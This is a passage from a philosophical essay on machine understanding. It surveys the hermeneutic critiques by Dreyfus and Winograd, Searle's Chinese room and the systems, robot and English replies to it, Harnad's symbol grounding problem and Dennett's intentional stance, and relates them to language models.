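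The weakest premise is that a device which manipulates representations has only the background that somebody could write down. The Dreyfus brothers themselves describe how Frank Rosenblatt, a rival of the symbolic school, set out to model networks of neurons, as physical devices or as simulations on a digital computer. A computer running such a simulation follows explicit rules, but only for updating numbers. Whatever the network has learned about eating or birthdays is stored in the strengths of its connections, which nobody wrote. The brothers also discuss a network by Geoffrey Hinton that learned about family relationships. Some of its units roughly matched features that people use, such as generation and nationality, but most had no recognisable meaning. So a computer that manipulates symbols by explicit rules can run a network with a skill that nobody has put into words.

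### A background learned from text

Language models are large networks that learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. No programmer tells them what "eating" means on a surgical ward. If a user mentions that a patient had bowel surgery yesterday and asks whether she is eating, a current model will ordinarily take the question in the surgical sense. If the user mentions anorexia instead, the answer will usually change. Winograd allowed for something like this when he wrote that the blindness of rule-based systems "need not apply to a system that has developed through situated experience", although he considered the networks of his day an unproven hypothesis.

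It is debatable whether learning from text counts as situated experience, because the writers were in the situations they described but the model was not. A critic could repair the argument by claiming that text cannot convey the background, since people leave out what everyone knows. A nurse who can tell that a patient is in pain from how he is lying in bed may never have put that knowledge into words.

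Evidence can count against this version more easily than against the original. Individual writers leave a lot out, but they leave out different things, and they also write manuals for trainees, novels and letters of complaint. A pattern that no single text states can still show up across millions of them. Text probably conveys how people use questions much better than how to turn a patient in bed without hurting her. So a system can have part of the background, and a model might have picked up a good deal of it with serious gaps.

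The Dreyfus brothers raised a different objection to networks, that any set of examples fits more than one pattern. When a network gives an unexpected answer, it may have generalised correctly by a different standard from its designers'. The designers can rule out the patterns they don't want, but then the network is relying on their common sense. To generalise as people do, the brothers suggest, a network might have to share our needs, desires and emotions, and have a body with similar movements and "possible injuries".

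This objection is weaker for models trained on text, because text is full of human judgements about which things are alike, and a model that departs from them will predict badly. A model could still agree with people in ordinary cases and disagree with them in strange ones. The mention of injuries also raises a new issue, which is that a model could interpret the doctor's question exactly as the nurse does even if the patient's recovery doesn't matter to it.

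### What mattering requires

Taylor thinks that being a living agent already means experiencing one's situation as having certain meanings. He calls this a sort of "proto-interpretation", which language then shapes. On this view, a language model has learned to use the word "shame" appropriately without first having the experience that the word helps people to articulate.

Some critics attribute the difference to the body. McGrath (2023), in *AI and the Human Difference*, cites Ragnar Fjelland's claim that computers are not in the world because they are not embodied, and that Dreyfus's arguments therefore still hold. But a body that moves and handles objects is not enough, since a warehouse robot has one and presumably nothing matters to it. Movement is not necessary either, since a completely paralysed person can still dread bad news. It seems more relevant that the person's body is alive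 and can be harmed.

Having goals is too weak a requirement. A chess program has the goal of winning, and it will keep pursuing it in Holt's burning house. Taylor's idea of a field helps explain what the program lacks. For people, winning at chess matters more or less than other things, and a fire changes its place among them. A programmer could give the machine many goals, including one about fires, and a way to weigh them. But these could all still be other people's goals, which was the limit Boden drew with her stopping points. McGrath thinks the decisive step would be a machine that sets goals we haven't determined. That can't be enough, though, because a program could pick new goals at random without caring about any of them.

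A more plausible requirement is that the system have needs of its own, so that things can go well or badly for it regardless of what anyone else wants from it. Tomato plants have such needs, since they need water, but a drought doesn't matter to them in the sense that humiliation matters to a person. To matter in that sense, something would have to affect both how well things go for the system and how its situation appears to it. That comes close to requiring feelings, and Taylor doesn't offer a way to tell whether a machine has any.

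It is also unclear how much understanding depends on having such a stake. The nurse doesn't have to be hungry to know what the doctor is asking. Someone who had never felt shame might learn when people feel it and what they do about it, but she would still seem to be missing something. So the case for requiring that things matter to the interpreter is strongest for concepts like shame and fairly weak for "eating".

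### Gordon's defence from within hermeneutics

Thomas Gordon's *Artificial Intelligence: A Hermeneutic Defense* (1992) replies to Winograd and Flores's 1986 book *Understanding Computers and Cognition*. Gordon accepts the hermeneutic account of language but uses it to defend AI. He argues that if words have no fixed meaning apart from their context, then neither does "intelligence". Nobody can then use hermeneutics to prove that machines can't be intelligent, because the proof would need a definition of intelligence that holds regardless of context. Gordon also refuses to say that machines are intelligent only metaphorically, since a metaphor presupposes a literal meaning.

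He recommends following the example of the law, where legislatures use vague terms such as "reasonable cause" and let the courts work out what they mean in particular cases. People should likewise evaluate particular AI systems for particular uses. For a commercial product, it may be enough that customers find it useful. If researchers built the system to test a hypothesis about the mind, they can evaluate it with the usual methods of science. If its decisions affect people's rights, those people should be able to challenge them in something like a legal hearing.

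Gordon has a good reply to anyone who tries to settle the matter by definition, but the argument from the background doesn't depend on a definition of intelligence. Winograd could stop using the word and still argue that a system of rules will misread "Is the patient eating?" in cases its programmers did not foresee. Gordon's reasoning also gives no support to anyone who claims in the abstract that machines *do* understand.

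### A language game with one accountable side

Hermeneutic critics have also drawn on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. His term "language game" refers to an activity, such as giving orders or telling jokes, in which words get their meaning from how the participants use them. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that exchanges between people and language models are a new kind of language game, in which only the people are subject to norms. Only people decide whether an output is correct, only people are accountable for it, and it matters only if people take it up. If a hospital's chatbot generates the message "The patient may eat", a nurse has to decide whether to rely on it, and the hospital is accountable for any harm.

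Fenoglio takes his key idea from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to take on a commitment that others can challenge. Anyone who can't defend the commitment loses the right to go on asserting it. Making a commitment requires a position in a social practice, so no ability would be enough to give a machine that position. Fenoglio departs from Dreyfus because he thinks a body would not help either. He accepts evidence that models have a limited, unreliable ability to report on their own internal states, but he thinks even a reliable report would not be a commitment.

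Winograd made a related point about expert systems in 1991. The person who writes the rules can't foresee how others will apply them, and the person who applies them can't vouch for the rules, so the result "belongs to no one". Fenoglio insists that people have to take responsibility for it. That is sensible, but it does little to settle whether models understand, which he treats as a secondary question. People can understand a subject without being responsible for work in it. For example, a lawyer who loses her licence still understands the law, though she can no longer act for clients.

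Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine a position of its own. On his account, whoever holds such a position must be open to sanctions and bear the consequences of losing entitlements. It is hard to see how anyone could sanction a machine with nothing to lose, so even this approach may require that something matters to the machine.

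## The Chinese room and Boden's reply

John Searle, a colleague of Dreyfus at Berkeley, attacked the sufficiency claim differently. Dreyfus and Winograd expected programs to misread what people say because nobody could write down enough of the background. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) supposed that programmers had completely succeeded. He argued that a computer running their program would still understand nothing, even though it would answer questions as well as a native speaker.

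Searle argued against "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things, and that its program explains how people understand them. He had no objection to "weak AI", which uses computers only as a tool for testing theories of the mind.

### A man following rules

Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. If you ask people whether he ate the hamburger, they will say no, although that isn't stated in the story. Schank's program could give answers of this kind because it had a "script", a stored representation of what people know about restaurants.

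Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and isn't sure he could tell it from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him what symbols to hand back. The rules identify the symbols by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions". They call the rules "a program" and the symbols he hands back "answers". Eventually he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers at writing them, that nobody reading the answers could tell he didn't know Chinese.

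The people outside also give him stories in English and questions about them, which he answers as any English speaker would. To them, his answers in both languages look equally good, but he understands only the English stories. Searle runs the program without understanding any Chinese, and he argues that a computer running it would have nothing he lacks. He concludes that running the program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

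The comparison with English also helps Searle answer the complaint that "understanding" is vague. He agrees that understanding comes in degrees, since he understands French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he thinks there are clear cases at both ends. He understands no Chinese, and he thinks his adding machine understands nothing, so he disagrees with Hauser about the pocket calculator.

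### The argument without the room

Searle later gave a separate argument that doesn't mention the room. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* reproduces his 1990 version, which comes to this:

1. Programs are purely formal.
2. Minds have contents.
3. Formal structure is not enough for content.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

Melnyk (1996), in *Searle's Abstract Argument Against Strong AI*, suspects that Searle may have meant the room only as a vivid dramatization of this argument. He reconstructs it using a machine that is supposed to be thinking about Vienna. Strong AI then amounts to the claim that there is a program P such that, necessarily, anything running P is thinking about Vienna:

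∃P □∀x (x runs P → x is thinking about Vienna).

The box means "necessarily", so if a computer running some program thought about Vienna partly because of what the computer was made of, that would not show that strong AI is true. To refute strong AI, Searle needs to show that, for every program, something could run it without thinking about Vienna.

On Melnyk's reconstruction, a program is a set of rules of the form "if the machine is in state S1 and receives input I1, it must go into state S2 and produce output O1". A machine runs the program if its physical states correspond one to one with the program's states and follow one another in the same pattern. The pattern has to hold for inputs the machine could have received as well as those it did. The rules specify only how the machine's states relate to one another, not whether any of them refers to, say, Vienna, which is why Searle can say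 that programming gives the states only a syntax.

Searle calls the third premise a conceptual truth and doesn't argue for it, so Melnyk supplies two examples. You could learn which strings of Russian words are grammatical, with nouns and verbs relabelled as symbols of type A and type B, and still not know what any word means. This shows only that *knowing* the syntax of a language is not enough for *knowing* its semantics. The second example, from formal logic, shows that the syntax doesn't fix the semantics, which is a stronger claim. A student can use the formula "Fa" to mean that Anna is a farmer in one exercise and that Austria is flat in the next, while the rules of logic stay the same. The premise seems right, so long as it concerns only how symbols relate to other symbols.

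### Where the meaning comes from

Some critics pointed out that the symbols in the room do have meanings, because they are in Chinese. Searle replied that these meanings are only derived, because they depend on outside interpreters. Intrinsic meaning is meaning that a state has without such interpreters. Haugeland, in a passage reproduced in the Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi course notes *Tuesday 2/20*, explains the difference with a sentence about Santa Claus. The ink on the page is about Santa only because people use it to express their thoughts about him. Those thoughts can't all get their meaning in the same way, so if there is any meaning at all, some of it must be intrinsic, or "original" in Haugeland's terms.

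Searle thinks that a computer's symbols are like ink on a page. They seem to be about something only because programmers and users take them to be. He allows that an artefact could think if it duplicated the relevant causes in the brain, so the fact that computers are artefacts, as books are, is not enough to support his view. Haugeland suggests that the important difference may lie in what a thing does with its meanings. A person relies on her beliefs when she acts and cares whether they are true, while a sentence on a page does neither. A computer that relied on its stored records to act would then be more like the person than the page, though it might still not care whether those records were true.

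Searle would not accept this because, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he identifies intrinsic meaning with conscious meaning. The thought experiment doesn't support that large further claim, because the man in the room is fully conscious while he works. Someone could accept the distinction between derived and intrinsic meaning and still think that a state that was never conscious might have intrinsic meaning.

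### The systems reply

The most common reply to the thought experiment is that the man is only part of a larger system, which also includes the rule-book, the scratch paper and the store of symbols. He doesn't understand Chinese, but perhaps the whole system does. A story from 1961, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes, provides a useful picture of such a system. In a stadium, 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours doing small calculations and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. None of them knew they were translating. (The story's author, Anatoly Mickevich, agreed with Searle's conclusion. His protagonist decides that simulated thinking isn't thinking.)

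Searle answers the systems reply by supposing that the man memorises the rules and symbols, does all the steps in his head, and works outdoors. The man still doesn't understand Chinese, and "there isn't anything in the system which isn't in him". Searle also thinks the systems reply would attribute understanding to far too many things. A stomach takes things in, puts things out, and on some description processes information in between, but it doesn't understand anything.

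Searle's comparison with the stomach is poor. Defenders of strong AI think that particular programs produce understanding, and nobody has suggested that a stomach runs one of them. His better answer is to imagine a person memorising the whole room, but this works only if a part of a person can't understand something the person doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several philosophers who reject this assumption. Jack Copeland compares the case to catching a cricket ball, which on one view requires some part of the mind to solve equations that the catcher could not solve.

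In David Cole's more radical version, if anyone understands the Chinese questions, it is a distinct person whom the running program creates, not the man. If someone asks in Chinese, "What did you have for breakfast?", the program might answer "noodles" when the man had toast, because the memories and tastes in its answers come from the program and its database. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose finds it implausible that a man's mental arithmetic could produce a second understanding that never touched his own consciousness. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad also thinks the thought experiment defeats the systems reply.

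Searle wrote in Scientific American (1990) that there is "a simple and decisive refutation" of strong AI. To refute it, he would have to show that nothing in the room understands Chinese. The man's ignorance shows only that the man doesn't, and against the other candidates Searle relies on how implausible they sound. But he is right that his opponents haven't established that anything in the room understands. They can't just point to the room's excellent answers, because the dispute is about whether such answers are enough. The exchange doesn't refute the sufficiency claim or give it much support.

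### The robot reply

Other critics agree that nothing in the room understands Chinese. They propose putting the computer inside a robot, with a camera to see and limbs to move about, hammer nails or eat. The symbol for "hamburger" would then have some connection with hamburgers.

Searle replies that these critics have conceded his point, because they no longer think that manipulating symbols is enough for understanding. He also repeats the thought experiment with the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols the man receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs. The man knows none of this and still only matches shapes.

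The charge of concession is correct, because if a machine also needs a camera, manipulating representations is not enough for understanding. But someone who holds the middle position, that a machine could be an interpreting subject, can accept this.

Only the repeated thought experiment bears on the middle position, and the abstract argument doesn't support that thought experiment. Melnyk observes that the third premise was about how symbols relate to one another, whereas the robot's symbols also have causal relations to nails and hamburgers. Searle would need a stronger premise, that no relations among symbols or between symbols and other things are enough for meaning. The examples from Russian and logic don't support that premise, because they involve only relations among symbols.

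Searle's remaining support is the intuition about the man in the robot's head. Jerry Fodor replied in 1980 that a man passing on symbols may be the wrong kind of causal link between a robot and the world, but that this doesn't make every link wrong. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right links were. So Searle still has to defend the stronger premise that no causal link would give the robot's symbols meaning, and defenders of the robot still have to say which links would.

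### The brain and the person

In *Escaping from the Chinese Room*, Boden (1988) rejects two claims she attributes to Searle. One is that computational theories can't help us understand mental processes because they are purely formal. The other is that computer hardware, unlike "neuroprotein", obviously lacks the causal powers to produce a mind.

Boden starts with the robot, which in her version throws bean sprouts into a wok. The man in its head knows nothing about bean sprouts, and Searle infers that the robot doesn't either. But the man plays the part of the robot's brain, and brains don't know about bean sprouts. A human cook's brain enables her to see bean sprouts, but it doesn't see them itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Boden as saying that "intentional states such as these are properties of people, not of brains". Treating the brain as the thing that understands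 is therefore a category mistake.

This is a good answer to the repeated thought experiment. No part of a cook's brain can see bean sprouts, but we wouldn't conclude that the cook can't see them. Likewise, we shouldn't conclude that the robot can't see them because the man doesn't know about them. The teaching notes *Boden's Reply* go further and say that Searle makes the controversial assumption that the brain *is* the person.

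Boden's objection removes a reason for denying that the robot understands, but it gives us no reason to think that it does. The objection also works less well against the memorised room, where the man walks about outdoors with the whole program in his head. He is certainly a person, and he doesn't understand Chinese. To resist Searle's conclusion in that case, Boden would have to say, like Copeland or Cole, that something other than the man might understand.

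### The English reply

Boden's best-known objection starts from something that Searle mentions in passing, which is that the rules are in English and the man understands them. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Problem Set 04* reproduces her main passage on this "English reply". Its central claims are these:

1. The man can run the program only because he understands the rule-book.
2. A computer running the same program understands its programming language in the way that the man understands the English of the rule-book.
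3. So running a program, whether a man or a machine does it, involves some understanding, at least of the instructions.

Boden says the man needs only a small part of English. He could have forgotten 99 per cent of his vocabulary, including "restaurant" and "chlorophyll", and it would make no difference. He may need words such as "find", "compare", "two", "triangular" and "window", though he could understand these much less fully than Searle does. He has to understand conditionals, since a rule might tell him to give out a squiggle if he sees a squoggle. He probably needs some way to express negation and the order of events. If the rules analyse the grammar of the Chinese sentences, he also needs words for grammatical categories. Boden says this fragment of English is equivalent to the programming language that a computer would need to give the same answers.

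Boden supports the comparison with a view about meaning. She writes that computational psychologists can treat the words and sentences of a natural language as "mini-programs", because they set off mental activity in anyone who understands them. Learning a language means setting up causal connections between words and the world, such as between "cat" and the thing on the mat, and between words and the many procedures, mostly hidden from introspection, that we use to interpret them.

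The English reply therefore attacks the first premise of the abstract argument, that programs are purely formal. Boden can accept that formal structure is not enough for content. She argues that a program does things when it runs on a machine, and that this gives it "a toehold in semantics". The semantics here is causal rather than denotational. A symbol's denotational meaning is what it stands for, and its causal meaning is what it gets the machine to do.

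Searle had already granted part of Boden's reply. He wrote that formal properties have no causal powers of their own except the power, in a running machine, to produce the next state. So he and Boden agree that a running program has effects, including producing the next state. They disagree about whether having such effects is a kind of meaning.

### Understanding an instruction or being triggered by it

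Suppose a computer program contains an instruction to compare two stored numbers and skip ahead if they are equal. In the machine, the instruction is a pattern of voltages. When the pattern reaches the processor, it opens some electronic gates and closes others, so that the circuit compares the numbers and the result determines which instruction comes next.

A man with the corresponding rule in English would get the same result. But he could also follow the rule if someone reworded it, notice it conflicts with another rule, realise he had misread it and go back, or decide to stop. The processor does none of this when it responds to the instruction, and doesn't need to. The only thing the two cases clearly share is that a mark leads to the right action.

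Many simple devices also use patterns or signals that have systematic effects. In a player piano, each hole in a roll of punched paper produces a particular note, but it would be odd to say that the piano understands the roll. Searle makes a similar point about automatic doors, which people say "know" when to open. He thinks we talk like this because our tools are extensions of our purposes, and that a door doesn't understand instructions from its photocell in the sense in which he understands English.

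Boden could answer that computers do more than pianos. The effect of an instruction depends on what is already in memory, and a computer can use the result of one step to choose the next. An instruction can also contain an address, a number that leads the processor to one place in memory. The address seems to pick out that place because of how the machine works, even if nobody is looking. This is probably the best argument that a computer's symbols stand for something without an outside interpreter, but what they stand for is inside the computer.

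A general argument also supports Boden. If following a rule always required understanding it as the man understands English, he would need further rules for understanding English, and so on without end. At some point, cells in his brain must respond to signals without understanding them. So we can't rule out that a machine understands just because, at the lowest level, signals trigger its parts.

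That argument is sound, but it doesn't help the English reply much. It suggests that understanding belongs to the whole that the triggered parts make up, as defenders of the systems reply think. The English reply was supposed to show that understanding lies in the response to the instructions. The analogy with the brain gives us no reason to think so, since we don't credit a brain cell with understanding the signals it receives.

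Boden's chapter contains a similar tension. She accuses Searle of a category mistake for describing the man, acting as the robot's brain, as understanding English. Yet the English reply depends on the man understanding English. She can avoid a contradiction if the reply grants Searle's description for the sake of argument, or if running a program involves "understanding" only in a much thinner sense than the one that applies to people. But in the second case, Searle can say that he never denied that programs involve understanding in the thinner sense, because his claim was about the sense in which people understand English.

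### How much the English reply would give

If the English reply worked, it would contradict Searle's claim that computers in general have zero understanding. Ron Chrisley, of the University of Sussex, defends the reply in *Weak Strong AI* to argue that a computer can achieve *some* cases of understanding solely by running a program. He thinks the Chinese room can't refute this because there is understanding in the room.

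But this would be an understanding of the instructions, not of the story. The man understands "compare" and "give out", but he still doesn't know that the story is about a hamburger. The same small vocabulary might be enough for a rule-book on sorting invoices. If a running program provided only an understanding of its instructions, a computer answering questions in Chinese might understand no more than one sorting invoices.

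Boden treats words as mini-programs. In Schank's program, for example, the symbol for "restaurant" starts a search through stored information about menus, waiters and bills. On her view, these connections are part of knowing a language, even though the man who carries out the search doesn't know what he is looking up. Knowing a language also requires connections between words and the world, and for these Boden turns to the robot, whose causal powers might allow its symbols to refer to real hamburgers. Her position is thus a version of the robot reply, in which understanding depends on both the program and the robot's contact with the world.

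### Photosynthesis and meaning

Boden also attacks Searle's positive view. Searle thinks that brains produce understanding because of their biological structure, and that anything else would need the same causal powers to understand. He allows that Martians with different chemistry might have these powers, and compares this to the question of whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. But he is confident that stones, toilet paper and water pipes are the wrong kind of stuff, even if someone builds a computer out of them.

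Boden finds the comparison between photosynthesis and intentionality deceptive. Biochemists can explain how chlorophyll helps to produce carbohydrates, so they know which of its features matter. Nobody has a similar explanation of how brain chemistry produces intentionality, and philosophers don't even agree about what intentionality is. Scientists do understand something about how neurons carry information. The light-sensitive cells in the eye are relevant to seeing because they detect light and transmit signals about it, and electronic devices can do at least some of that too.

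The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagines surgeons gradually replacing the cells in a woman's brain with chips that give the same outputs for the same inputs. She goes on talking as before. If Searle is right that the brain's physical make-up matters, Pylyshyn says, at some point she would stop meaning anything by her words. It is hard to see what would justify that conclusion if we don't know what her old cells were contributing.

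Searle's partial answer is that a simulation isn't the thing it simulates. A simulated rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet, and simulated photosynthesis wouldn't make sugar. This is persuasive if understanding is a product, as sugar is, but less so if understanding is more like adding up a bill, because a computer that simulates an accountant's additions gives totals that the customer can use. Neither Searle nor Boden has shown which comparison is better.

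Boden gives good reasons to doubt Searle's confidence about which materials could have the causal powers to produce a mind, but he could give up that confidence and keep his abstract argument. That argument concludes that running a program isn't enough for a mind, which doesn't depend on any view about what else brains have. His conclusions about causal powers need a further premise, that brains cause minds.

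### Which account of a program

Melnyk attacks the same premise as the English reply, but he doesn't claim that processors understand instructions. He argues that Searle has assumed one account of what it takes to run a program. On that account, a machine's states need only follow one another in the right pattern, regardless of what causes them or what they are connected to.

On Melnyk's alternative account, a machine runs a program only if its states follow the pattern and at least some of them also have particular causal connections with the outside world. For example, the state playing the role of input I1 might have to depend on red objects, and the state playing the role of I2 on round ones. A machine without the right sensors would then not be running the program, however well its states matched the pattern. If such connections can give states their meaning, running a program could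 be enough for thinking about Vienna. A defender of the robot reply would no longer have to concede Searle's point, because the connections with the world would be part of running the program.

This account may save strong AI by changing what it claims. Programmers normally say they can copy a program from a robot to a desktop computer and run it there, with recorded data in place of the camera. On this account, the desktop computer wouldn't be running the same program. Searle made a similar complaint when critics suggested that future machines might have whatever causal processes understanding requires. He said they had trivialised the project by redefining AI as whatever produces cognition.

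Melnyk's account isn't trivial in that way, because it requires particular connections and allows very different machines to have them. He has a fair case that Searle never defended the premise that programs are purely formal. But whether we count the robot's connections to red objects as part of running its program is mostly a choice of words. Either way, Searle and his opponents would still have to show whether a machine with those connections could understand.

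## Whether being interpretable as a mind is enough

Stevan Harnad agrees with Searle about the Chinese room, but he expects more of robots. People can interpret a suitably programmed computer's symbols as the thoughts of somebody who understands, and that interpretation may keep making sense for as long as they continue. Harnad (1990) argues in *Lost in the hermeneutic hall of mirrors* that this doesn't show that the computer thinks.

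### The hall of mirrors

A fortune-teller sees a ship in a cup of tea leaves and predicts a voyage. When her client doubts it, she points to a clump of leaves that looks like a harbour. The harbour seems to confirm the ship, but she read both into the leaves. Harnad calls this getting lost in the "hermeneutic hall of mirrors", because the apparent support for an interpretation is the same interpretation reflected back.

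Computers are more deceptive than tea leaves because the readings we give their symbols hang together. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, makes this part of the definition of a symbol system. He also requires the system's rules to be explicit, so a thermostat doesn't qualify. It behaves as if it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but no marks inside it spell out that rule. A payroll program does qualify. Harnad's argument then runs roughly as follows:

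1. Every symbol system is open to a systematic interpretation, or it wouldn't be a symbol system.
2. An interpretation can be systematic and still be false.
3. Whether something thinks is a matter of fact, which doesn't depend on how people interpret it.
4. So the fact that people can systematically interpret a symbol system as thinking doesn't show that it thinks.

Harnad (1990), in *Against Computational Hermeneutics*, offers a way to check how much of the meaning comes from the reader. Eric Dietrich had argued that symbols mean something to a machine running the programming language Lisp, because the machine has to look up a variable's value and so treats the variable as denoting that value. Harnad replaces the symbols in Dietrich's passage with "squiggle-squiggle, squoggle-squoggle", and the passage then describes a machine that gets from one meaningless shape to another by looking it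 up. The substitution leaves intact the causal route from the variable to its value, which Boden might call a toehold in semantics, but that route leads only to another symbol.

Harnad's first premise isn't enough to show that interpretability is no evidence of thinking. By definition, a symbol system has *some* systematic interpretation, but it need not have one as a thinker. We can interpret a payroll program as calculating wages, but not as grieving for a friend. As Haugeland's coded equations showed, few interpretations make sense of all of a machine's outputs. If a computer's messages made sense as conversation for years, something about the computer would have to explain this. It might understand, or programmers who understood the language might have built it to produce such messages. Harnad's argument shows that we can't infer understanding from the interpretation alone, but it doesn't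 rule understanding out.

### Flying and thinking

To support the second premise, Harnad compares thinking with flying. Engineers can interpret the numbers in a simulation as an aeroplane's speed and altitude, and the interpretation may be accurate in every detail, but the computer does not fly. Computers can simulate almost any physical process, including a furnace heating a house. If being systematically interpretable as doing something were enough to do it, a computer running these simulations would fly and heat a house.

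Michael Dyer held that thinking depends on how a system is organised, whatever it is made of. In *Harnad responds*, Harnad answers that motion and wetness don't work this way, since a simulated planet doesn't move and a simulated fluid isn't wet. Unlike these, thought can't be observed by outsiders, so a critic might suspect that it is present in the simulation. Harnad replies that physicists can't observe quarks directly either, and nobody thinks that simulating matter produces real quarks.

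The simulated aeroplane shows that being interpretable as something isn't always enough to be that thing. But thinking might be more like adding up a bill, which a simulation really does. The same objection applies to Searle's simulated rainstorm. To rule out the possibility that thinking is like addition in this way, Harnad relies on the man who memorises the Chinese rules and reports that he understands nothing. People who defend the systems reply argue that the man wouldn't be in a position to know.

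### A dictionary with no way out

Suppose you tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each string of characters you looked up would lead only to more characters, and you would never reach anything you understood. Harnad thinks this would be difficult for someone who already speaks a language. Codebreakers manage something similar, but they know another language and a good deal about the world. He thinks it would be impossible for someone learning a first language, even with access to the whole of Chinese literature.

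A computer that has only symbols is like a person with no first language. The *symbol grounding problem* is the question of how its symbols could get their meaning from something other than more symbols or the people who read them.

In Harnad's solution, a robot that uses the word "horse" needs internal copies of the patterns that horses cast on its cameras, so that it can compare one sight with another. The copies alone aren't enough to recognise horses, because there are too many of them and they blend into the patterns other things produce. The robot also has to learn which features reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and anything else it might confuse with them. A neural network could do this by trying out names and adjusting its connections when it gets one wrong. The name "horse" would then have a causal link to horses.

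Once the robot has learned "stripes" in the same way, it can get a further word by combining symbols:

zebra = horse & stripes.

Someone who had never seen a zebra could use this definition to recognise the first one she met. The same kind of definition also works for things nobody could meet. In *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem*, Harnad (1993) invents a "peekaboo unicorn", a horse with a horn that vanishes whenever anyone tries to detect it. We understand the description because we understand its parts.

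The same paper explains how a system can be wrong. In its example, creatures live on mushrooms where poisonous toadstools look much the same. They get sick if they eat a toadstool and go hungry if they leave a good mushroom, so they gradually learn to tell the two apart. No outside interpreter has to point out their mistakes. But the creatures have a stake in the result, whereas a robot that sorted mushrooms for a cannery might be wrong only by the cannery's standards.

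Harnad thinks that picking out the things words refer to is most of what a mind has to do, and he expects much of that work to involve processes other than symbol manipulation. So he doesn't think programmers could solve the problem by writing a symbol system and then attaching a camera. Putting a simulated robot in a simulated world wouldn't help either, because its symbols would be linked only to other symbols. Harnad calls this simulated grounding.

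### The pen-pal test and the robotic test

Harnad describes Turing's test as a test for pen-pals, in which the candidate only has to exchange written messages, for a lifetime if necessary. He objects that everything depends on how the judges interpret the messages. In his own *Total Turing Test*, the candidate must also see, handle, name and describe real things as a person would. If it writes that the cat is on the mat, it must also be able to find the cat. It would go on picking out cats with its symbol CAT even if nobody took the symbol to mean cat. Harnad considers also requiring its nerve cells and molecules to match ours, but thinks this would be asking too much.

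Harnad admits that passing the robotic test wouldn't prove that a machine means anything. In 1990 he wrote that being grounded was surely as necessary to thinking as being airborne is to flying. In 1993 he said that nobody can prove grounding is either necessary or sufficient for meaning. An ungrounded system might have meanings of its own, and a robot that passed the test might have none. He is only betting that the robot would have a mind. In his reply to Dyer, he says that beyond the robotic test we can only trust.

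### What "really" adds

Harnad insists that a symbol's really being about cats differs from its merely being interpretable as about them. He can explain part of this difference without mentioning consciousness. The robot's symbol CAT is connected to cats without the help of an interpreter, whereas the word "cat" in a book needs one. The mushroom-eaters can likewise misidentify a toadstool without anyone watching. We can investigate such connections without settling whether the robot or the mushroom-eaters feel anything.

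But if that were the whole difference, a robot that passed the robotic test would really mean things, and Harnad would not need to bet that it does. He thinks there is a further fact. In his reply to Dietrich, he says that each of us knows what it feels like to think, that this is what the word "think" literally means, and that there is no reason yet to believe the ability to think can be separated from the ability to feel. Elsewhere he explains that words mean nothing to a book because a book isn't the kind of thing that anything can mean something to.

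So he needs to appeal to consciousness only to explain what a grounded robot might still lack. Someone who doubts that thinking requires feeling can accept his case for grounding and reject his further doubt about the robot. But anyone who agrees with him that thinking requires feeling should treat the robotic test only as evidence of a mind, because it can't directly show whether the symbols matter to the robot.

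### Belief as a pattern that predicts

Harnad includes Daniel Dennett among his targets because Dennett recommends interpreting a chess program as thinking that it should get its queen out early. Dennett denies that there is a further fact of the kind Harnad wants. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) holds that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". To use this strategy, which he calls the *intentional stance*, you work out what the thing ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose. You then predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true.

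Dennett illustrates this with a contest between a human and a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle. They overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone. She is surprised that her caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to calculate every turn and touch of the brakes on the way. A Martian who didn't think in terms of beliefs would find the human's success miraculous. He would also miss something real, which is that countless other routes and movements would have led to the same dinner.

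The intentional stance therefore differs from reading tea leaves, because its predictions can fail. If the car never came, the human would have to revise what she thought the caller believed or wanted. Dennett does not count a lectern as a believer, because attributing beliefs and desires to it adds no power to predict what it will do. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we already knew it would stay put and chose the belief and the desire to fit.

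Dennett allows that people deceive and contradict themselves, and that two interpretations of someone may then predict her behaviour equally well. He thinks there is then no fact about which of the two sets of beliefs she has. It is still a fact that both interpretations work about equally well and that most others would not. A stronger realist would say that she must have one set of beliefs or the other, even if we can't find out which.

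### The coin machine in Panama

In later work, Dennett applied this to what thoughts are about, using the example of a soft-drink machine built in the United States. When a customer inserts a quarter, a device in the machine enters a state he calls Q and accepts the coin. Some metal slugs also put it into Q. We call this a mistake, although the device responds to slugs and quarters by the same physical laws. It counts as a quarter detector that sometimes errs, rather than a perfect detector of quarters and slugs, only because its makers and owners intended it to detect quarters.

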